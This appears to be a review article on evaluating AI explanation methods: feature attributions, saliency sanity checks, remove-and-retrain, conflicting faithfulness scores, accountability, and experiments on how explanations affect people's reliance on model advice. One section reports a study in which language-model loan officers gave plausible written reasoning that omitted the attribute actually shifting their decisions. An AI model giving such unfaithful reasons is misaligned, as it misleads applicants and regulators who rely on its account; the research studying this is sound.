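# Evaluating explanation methods for AI: faithfulness, human usefulness, governance and accountability

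## Explanation methods, their audiences and the ways to judge them

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) model gave a certain output, or of how the model works in general. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many authors use the two names interchangeably. It exists because accurate models are often hard to understand. A simple credit score adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment, so a reader can see how the total was reached. A neural network may combine the same facts through millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading them. Most explanation methods are therefore post-hoc, meaning that they take a trained model that was not designed to be readable and reconstruct an account of what it does.

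Some AI systems do not need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, because either mistakes have no serious consequences or people already trust the system after long use. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from the system. For example, a bank can measure how many of its borrowers default, but it cannot list in advance every way a credit model might discriminate, so someone has to examine the reasons for the model's decisions.

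Explanations help only if the reasons they give are good, and researchers mostly check them with technical tests. In *XALIGN*, a study of a tool for comparing explanations, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests guarantee little. An explanation can accurately represent a flawed model, or stay stable from case to case and still be uninformative.

### Six explanations of one refused loan

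Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from a woman who earns £30,000 a year and has one missed payment on her record.

A **feature attribution** gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income or payment record, a number for its share in the output. The best-known kind uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the extra profit she brings when she joins a group of colleagues, averaged over all the groups she could join. In a credit model, features take the place of employees and the score takes the place of profit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, describes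 the attributions as steps from the score the model would give with no information about the applicant to the score it gave.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. The average applicant scores 60 and this one scores 35. If her income goes in first, the score drops to 50, and the missed payment then takes it down to 35. If the missed payment goes in first, the score drops to 55, and her income does the rest. Income costs her 10 points in one order and 20 in the other, so its Shapley value is −15. The missed payment gets −10, and together they account for the gap of 25. For *n* features the general formula is

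φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *i*, v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, which is why software usually estimates the values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable-looking conditions at once: they sum to the actual output, they give nothing to a missing feature, and they never fall when a feature's contribution grows. But most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the method must substitute a value, and the attributions depend on which value it uses. Chen and colleagues compared attributions from two equivalent models for the same man, using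 zero as the substitute. His gender received an attribution of 0 when the data coded "male" as 0, and −10 when the data coded it as 1. Another common choice is to substitute values typical of people who share the applicant's known features. This spreads credit over correlated features, including ones the model never uses, so a postcode could receive some of the attribution for a refusal by a model that ignores postcodes.

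A **saliency map** is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. If a model assessed a mortgage application from a photograph of the house, the map might highlight a cracked wall. A **rationale** is a selected part of the input, usually a few words, offered as the basis of the output, such as the phrase "between jobs" in a loan applicant's covering letter.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. They hold all other variables constant and favour the smallest change that flips the result. Several different changes would usually flip it, and the smallest may be useless to the applicant,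 who may be able to raise her income but cannot undo last year's missed payment. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one, and they argue that none of this requires the bank to disclose the model's inner workings.

Researchers who want to understand how a model computes its decisions use **analysis of the model's internals**. They might use a technique called probing to check whether the network's intermediate values encode the applicant's ethnicity, even though the form doesn't ask for it. Other techniques split those values into recognisable components or trace which of them drive the decision.

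Finally, the bank might use a language model as its loan officer. The model can then produce **written reasoning** (often called a chain of thought) before it gives a decision. This looks the most like the explanation a human officer would give, so it is a useful case for studying what can go wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers. An automated procedure wrote two versions of each synthetic application that differed in one attribute, compared the decisions, and checked whether the written reasoning cited that attribute as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) approved one application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but wrote in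 the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

Either letter would satisfy most readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, have the vocabulary for what is wrong with it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model did. The letters are plausible and, in those cases, not faithful. (The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues mean "bias" as a systematic shift, which may or may not amount to discrimination. Language models also wrote the paired applications, and some pairs may differ in more than the intended attribute.)

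Conversely, a faithful explanation can seem wrong. In the same experiments, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, again mostly without citing the wording. If an applicant was refused because of the tone of her letter, a faithful explanation would name the tone, and she would probably think the explanation was a mistake.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted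 punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answer.

So faithfulness needs its own tests, such as deleting the supposedly decisive words to see whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sensibly adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies and therefore deviates from the model somewhere, so a single counterexample proves little. Users need to know whether the explanation is faithful enough to rely on for this model and this sort of input.

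### Three levels of evaluation

Whether an explanation is useful is a separate matter, and the evidence on it varies widely in strength. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to actual use.

**Application-grounded evaluation**, as Doshi-Velez and Kim call it, tests explanations with real users doing the real task. A bank's own loan officers, for example, would work through real files, some with explanations and some without, and the researchers would count how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same work. Such a study takes experts' time and careful design, but it directly tests whether an explanation serves its purpose. A good result is therefore strong evidence, at least for that task and those users.

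**Human-grounded evaluation** tests people on a simplified task. Lay volunteers replace the loan officers, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's decision from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the loan to be approved. These experiments can test general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best when short of time, but they cannot establish that a loan officer with a queue of applicants will decide better. Asking volunteers to choose the better explanation is a weaker test still, since it may measure little beyond plausibility.

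**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, which is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome that matters. This takes only computing time and needs no ethics approval. It makes sense for immature methods, for cases where experiments on people would be unethical, and for refining a kind of model that human studies have already validated. It can establish only how well a method performs on the proxy. Tests of faithfulness, which check how well an explanation reflects the model, are usually functionally-grounded too. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language processing, uses the term "functionally-grounded" for such tests.

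Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the claim should match the evaluation, so a paper that claims to improve lending decisions should test lending decisions. Researchers have found this hard to follow, and the 2021 survey reports that tests on the real application are rare in language processing because they take so long. Even when experts take part, the evidence can be thin. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tried their comparison tool on weather data and on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants. In both, rules extracted from a model sometimes disagreed with feature attributions for the same model. Three specialists then judged the tool useful for avoiding over-trust. The researchers place this evaluation closest to the application-grounded level, but three favourable opinions do not show that the tool improved anyone's decisions.

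### Four audiences

How useful an explanation is also depends on the user. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four groups by what they know and want to do, and suggests which methods suit each. Its "operators" are the doctors and bankers who work with a model's outputs. The wider term "deployer" also covers the organisation that puts the model to use.

| Audience | Its question about the refused loan | Methods that Dhar and colleagues suggest |
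|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model working as intended, and if not, what needs fixing? | Feature attribution, analysis of internals |
| Deployer | Should we follow the model's advice on this applicant? | Counterfactuals |
| Affected person | Why did they refuse me, and what can I do about it? | Counterfactuals |
| Auditor or regulator | Is the model fair, robust and lawful across all applicants? | Feature attribution, counterfactuals, probing |

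A user study could overturn any of these proposed pairings, but they show why one explanation rarely serves everyone. A developer may need a map of the network's components, which the applicant can't use. The applicant's counterfactual gives an auditor almost no information about how the model treats other applicants.

In practice, developers have benefited most from explanation methods. In *Explainability won't save AI*, a commentary for the US research institute Brookings, Jessica Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these methods. Most used them internally, to help their engineers with sanity checks and to find spurious correlations. Participants said that privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good information in real time kept them from giving explanations to end users. Practice may have changed since then.

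Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are a more recent audience. They ask the kinds of questions a developer or an auditor would ask. They want explanations because nobody can test a complex system in every situation, and because a system may be optimising a stand-in for the intended goal while its outputs look fine.

### What an explanation can contribute to accountability

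Policy documents often mention explanation and accountability together. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on European public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, and another body may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still secure redress. Bovens argues that if consequences are not possible, the actor is merely providing information.

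In the loan case, the actor is the bank, and the forum could be a court or a financial regulator. An explanation of the refusal can supply part of the account the bank must give, and it gives the forum something definite to question. But an explanation cannot create the obligation to answer or a forum with the power to judge. Bovens makes the same point about transparency, which may be a precondition of accountability but does not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Explaining an output is also different from justifying conduct. An attribution of −15 to income may correctly describe the model without showing why the bank chose that model or whether it ever checked it for discrimination.

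Faithfulness matters here as well. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences. A regulator who read only the language model's remarks on debt-to-income ratios would similarly look for a fault in the wrong place.

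Four questions therefore apply to any explanation method in use, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next:

1. Is the explanation faithful to the model?
2. Does it help its audience to understand, decide or act better than they would without it?
3. Does it meet a governance need, such as a lender's duty to give reasons or an auditor's task of finding a dangerous flaw?
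4. Can a forum use it to hold someone to account?

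## Saliency maps and text rationales: what faithfulness scores measure

Judging a saliency map by eye is easy but unreliable. For example, a neural network labels a photograph "bird", and a saliency method colours the pixels that supposedly mattered, which fall on the bird. This isn't good evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape or plumage, because a method that ignored the network and only traced the outlines in the photograph would colour much the same pixels.

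The basic saliency method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "bird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers refined the method. Guided backpropagation throws away negative values as it works backwards through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each value covers a large patch of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

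### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these methods by breaking the network on purpose. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that depends on what the network learned should fall apart along with it. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
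3. Repeat this for the next layer down, and so on, until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several numerical measures, including whether the pixels stayed in the same order of importance. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

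The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. The integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after several stages of randomization, even though their signed importance values stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image is visible even when the gradient is random.

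In their other test, which randomises the data, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". They trained the same kind of network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues argue by analogy that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

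Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training. Adebayo and colleagues explained this using a toy network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. In a patch of plain sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. It changes only at edges, where the image itself changes. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

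A method that fails these tests is no use for debugging a model, since the map would look the same whether or not the model had a bug. But the result depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on composite images that held two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. One plausible reason for its earlier failure is that a photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight, so even a method sensitive to the network may produce similar maps for a trained and a random one. The paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

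### Deleting pixels and retraining

A map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. Deleting the highlighted pixels usually makes the network's accuracy collapse, but this doesn't show that the map is right, because deleting random pixels has the same effect. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed this with ResNet-50, a common image network that classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with an average colour.

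An image that is nine-tenths flat colour is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. To separate the two causes, Hooker and colleagues trained new networks on images with 90% of the pixels missing. These networks reached 63.53% accuracy, so missing information explains only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

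Their remedy is called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels in every training and test image and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. They trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measured accuracy on the altered test images. The better a method is at finding informative pixels, the further accuracy should fall. They compared each method with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

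Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on all three image collections and at every level of deletion. They also did no better than the edge filter. Averaging noisy copies with SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random.

These results agree poorly with those of the randomisation tests. Gradients passed those tests but did worse than random guessing here. Guided backpropagation failed them, yet SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation produced the best rankings on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. A developer who chose a method because it did well on one test would have little reason to expect it to do well on the other.

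Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that remove-and-retrain also has a weakness, because the retrained network is not the one the map is supposed to explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. But a new network can also learn to use pixels that the original ignored. The score therefore depends partly on how much information about the label remains in the picture, whether or not the original network used it.

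Song, Cha and Seo (2023) exploited this gap in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring finished saliency maps. Blurring does not use the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the network to the map. It should not make the map a better explanation, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter, which replaces each value with the highest value nearby, did so in 74 of 81. On ROAD, a revised version of the benchmark, the counts were 78 and 76.

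The likely cause is the shape of the deleted area. A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid block may hide the whole bird. Song and colleagues tested this on bird photographs without using any saliency method. Networks retrained after a random half of the pixels was deleted still reached 71% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle. By the benchmark's logic, the rectangle is a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, even though it contains no information about any network.

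*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already hinted at this. GradCAM and another method slightly outscored the one the paper proposes. The researchers suspected that the rival maps scored higher because they were smoother, and their own method caught up once they smoothed its maps. Smoothness may also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tend to delete whole objects. The effect is not universal, though. Many of the differences Song and colleagues measured are small, and the results were inconclusive for GradCAM, whose maps are already smooth.

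### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Researchers who work on text mostly use deletion without retraining. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. Comparing a model's rationale with the human one measures plausibility. For faithfulness they proposed two other scores. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on the full text x, and let R be the rationale:

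sufficiency loss = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency loss, which means that it supports the prediction on its own, and high comprehensiveness, which means that the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they do not claim that these scores are the best. Both scores also have the same problem as deleting pixels, since a text reduced to a few loose words is unlike the texts in the training data.

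For feature attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score called infidelity. If φ is the list of attributions and I is a perturbation, meaning a list of the amounts by which someone lowers each input, then

infidelity = E_I [ ( φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

φ·I is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many perturbations, so zero is perfect.

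A small example shows how these scores can conflict. Suppose a lender's model checks covering letters for two phrases, "between jobs" and "gambling debts". Call the four words A, B, C and D. The model's refusal score is 0.9 if a letter contains both A and B or both C and D, and 0.1 otherwise. One applicant's letter contains all four words.

| Rationale | Score with only these words | Score without them | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
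|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B}: "between", "jobs" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, C}: "between", "gambling" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By sufficiency, {A, B} is a perfect rationale and {A, C} is a terrible one. Comprehensiveness reverses the ranking. Deleting {A, B} removes "between jobs" but leaves "gambling debts" in place, so the model still refuses, while deleting {A, C} removes one word from each phrase and leaves neither phrase intact. The two tests disagree even though the example has no noise and we know exactly how the model works.

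Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations, so it can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders. One attribution for the letter gives every word 0. Another gives each of the four words its Shapley value of 0.2, since they contribute equally to raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9. If the perturbations delete one word at a time, the score does not change, because one phrase always remains intact. The zeros then have an infidelity of 0, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.04. If the perturbation deletes all four words at once, the score falls by 0.8, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the zeros have an infidelity of 0.64.

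Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the perturbations are tiny changes to single features, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If they delete one feature at a time, it is occlusion, which scores each feature by the effect of removing it. If they delete random groups of features with a certain weighting, it is the Shapley value. In the last two cases, the attribution also has to be multiplied by the input. Yeh and colleagues present it as a strength that one formula unifies several methods, but this also means that the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best.

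### Disagreement among scores

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that all three scores can conflict on a single output. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the conflict does not depend on odd behaviour. They compare three attributions, and for the two rationale scores they use the two features with the highest attributions as the rationale.

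| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does better on one score. This proves that the scores can conflict, but not that they often do. Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies that found disagreement in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychometrics, which checks whether psychological tests measure anything consistently, and found that the scores for saliency maps do not measure a single notion of faithfulness. Barr and colleagues (2023) and Krishna and colleagues (2024) also documented disagreement. A 2025 study judged some of these scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

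An auditor who has to report whether an explanation is faithful can therefore get the answer she wants by choosing the score. She may also affect the result unintentionally by using a software package's default score.

### Three choices inside every score

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) had already observed that definitions of faithfulness differ in how they perturb the input and how they quantify the model's response. Shanklin and colleagues turn this kind of observation into a general formula. They rewrite eight existing scores in the form

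faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω) ]

where ν determines which comparisons to make, ℓ determines what counts as a favourable response from the model in each comparison ω, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number.

A score can use few or many comparisons. Comprehensiveness uses one, measuring how far the model's score falls when the whole rationale is deleted. The area over the perturbation curve is a related score that averages the drops from deleting the top-ranked feature, then the top two, then the top three. Both count a fall in the model's score as favourable, so they differ only in ν.

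Faithfulness scores differ in which change to the model's output they treat as favourable. Under comprehensiveness the model's score should fall, under sufficiency it should stay high, and under infidelity it should change by the amount the explanation predicts. The prediction gap on important features treats a change in either direction as favourable. If deleting a word the explanation marks as important makes the model more confident, the result supports the explanation under the prediction gap but counts against it under comprehensiveness.

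Most scores then take an average, but a few take a correlation, and the two can give very different results. Doubling a set of perfectly accurate attributions leaves the correlation between predicted and actual changes perfect, but raises the infidelity from zero to a possibly large value. Whether the doubled attributions are still faithful depends on whether the reader takes them as amounts or only as relative weights.

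Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a list of highlighted words can be read as more than one description. "Between jobs" could mean that these words are enough for a refusal, which is true of the lender's model above, or that the refusal depends on them, which is false. The choice of score determines which reading is tested, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this choice needs reasons. These can come from the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, from rules about what it must disclose, or from the purpose of the disclosure. Their case study is the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

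For the lender's letter, the better score depends on what the reader wants to know. If the applicant wants to know which words would have to be removed from her file to reverse the refusal, comprehensiveness is the better test. If her adviser wants to know whether the model had at least one sensible ground for refusing, sufficiency is the better test, because it checks whether a set of words is enough by itself to produce the refusal. In both cases, the evaluator still has to choose what text, if any, should replace the deleted words.

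Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores differ in what they define, not in how well anyone computes them, because their formula reproduces the ranking of each original score exactly. If the scores were instead noisy measurements of one true quantity, researchers could respond to disagreement by building better measures and checking whether they converge. But we would then expect the existing scores to approximate the same set of comparisons, and they don't. Shanklin and colleagues concede that some choices, such as what to put in place of a deleted feature, could count as either part of the definition or a source of error, depending on the setting.

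This reply is clearly right about the lender's letter, where every number is exact and the conflict remains. It is less decisive for the disagreements that researchers find in experiments, where measurement error and differences in purpose probably both play a part. For instance, remove-and-retrain favors blurred maps, which looks like a measurement error that no purpose would justify. The formula also covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes remove-and-retrain, and only scores computed from the model's outputs. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would still say that all eight scores measure the wrong thing, even though they fit one formula.

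Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a more radical objection. They treat a post-hoc explanation as a simpler model of the original model. If the explanation matched the original completely, they argue, people could just read the original. They conclude that any post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful, or at best its faithfulness is unknown. This objection has some force against explanations that try to replicate a whole model, but much less against those that make a limited claim. For example, the statement "The words 'between jobs' are enough for a refusal" is simpler than the lender's model and still entirely true of it.

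### When a faithful attribution credits an irrelevant feature

A definite and true claim about a model can still mislead someone who wants to know about the world. Suppose a clinic wants to know how much its patients weigh but has to weigh them in their clothes. It records x₁, the weight of the patient and clothes together, and x₂, the weight of identical clothes on a separate scale. The model computes x₁ − x₂ and is always right. Assume for simplicity that heavier patients do not wear heavier clothes. Then x₂ is unrelated to the patient's weight, and knowing x₂ alone would not help anyone guess that weight.

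Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. The feature x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise, and the model subtracts x₂ from x₁ to recover the signal. For a 70 kg patient wearing 3 kg of clothes, the attributions relative to a baseline of zero are +73 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. These attributions are faithful because the model uses x₂ and would give an answer 3 kg too high without it.

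The attribution (1, −1) also has zero infidelity, whichever perturbations the evaluator picks, because it predicts a change of I₁ − I₂, which is exactly the change that occurs. Infidelity penalises the attribution (1, 0), which leaves out the irrelevant feature and includes only the one related to the patient's weight. Its average squared error is E[I₂²], which is above zero if any perturbation changes x₂.

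This result is correct if the question is which features the model uses, but people may think attributions show which features are related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a saliency map highlight healthy tissue may conclude that the tissue shows a sign of disease, when the model only uses it to correct for the scan's brightness. Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), which Shanklin and colleagues cite, that researchers should formally specify what an explanation is meant to achieve. Specifying the goal would help in the example of the clinic's scales, because the features the model uses there differ from those related to the outcome, and making an attribution more faithful to the model would not make it identify the latter.

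The same ambiguity may affect one of the arguments for remove-and-retrain. Hooker and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 16 features. Four carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a common source of noise. They deleted the 12 uninformative features first, following the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as proof that plain deletion can make a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started deleting the informative features.

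But the 12 features are suppressors. A linear model trained on all 16 can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the standard fitting method that Hooker and colleagues used will generally give them some weight. If so, deleting them without retraining lowered accuracy because the trained model relied on them, which means that plain deletion gave the right answer about the model and remove-and-retrain gave the right answer about the data.

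## Apartment prices and AI advice: experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail to help the person who reads it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a simple model worked changed how well people used it. The model predicted the price of an apartment on New York's Upper West Side by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. These numbers were a perfectly faithful explanation because they were the whole model, and anyone who saw them could work out any price it would give.

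### Transparent and hidden price models

The four experiments involved 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated apartment prices. A model helped all of them except a control group of 252. Some got the two-feature model above, and others got one that used six more facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. About half of the people with a model saw how it worked, and the rest saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

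After ten practice apartments, each participant went through twelve new ones. She guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price herself. If m is the model's prediction, g is her guess at it and e is her own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − e|

A participant with a small simulation error can predict the model's output. A small deviation means that she follows the model, which is good when the model is roughly right and bad when it is far off.

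People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were clearly the best at simulating it. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its workings hidden followed theirs. Following it would have made their estimates more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites average errors from this research of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone.

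The last two apartments tested whether people caught the model's large errors. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model prices it at about $1.5 million, but would price it at about $800,000 with a single bathroom. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Everyone with a model overestimated this apartment's price compared with the control group, and people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the workings again made worse estimates than people who didn't, and the control group made the best estimates.

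A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction as a share of the gap between it and her first estimate. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. Transparency made no significant difference to this measure. It also no longer made people worse at detecting the model's errors, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment before the model's numbers could distract them.

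The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people. Half saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again did worse at correcting its errors than people who didn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the researchers' view that the extra numbers overloaded people and made them overlook odd cases. A bank or hospital, though, would first have to work out which cases deserve a warning, and the researchers suggest training another model to do it.

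### Appropriate reliance

Participants would have done better on most of the ordinary apartments if they had agreed with the model more, but worse on the unusual ones, so more trust is not an improvement in itself. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. She would also get 80 right on her own. The table shows invented results with and without explanations.

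| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong advice she accepts (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement with the model | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |

Explanations raise her agreement with the model by 12 points but leave her accuracy unchanged, because she accepts six more pieces of good advice and six more of bad. A survey of her trust would probably make the explanations look successful. The bank may even be worse off if her new errors are loans to people who can't repay and the errors she now avoids were refusals of good customers.

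The table also shows that the officer and the model make 84 correct decisions together, while either alone would make 80. Researchers call this complementary performance. It comes from the officer overruling the model when the model is wrong, and explanations did not improve it here.

This way of counting grades each decision by its outcome, which can be harsh. If a model is usually better than the person deciding and nothing about a case looks odd, accepting its advice is sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance.

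### Right advice, wrong advice and confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues began from a flaw in earlier studies. Several had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in each of them the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with AI help scored 74.6% and the AI alone scored 87.0%. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often will raise their scores, whether or not it helps them understand.

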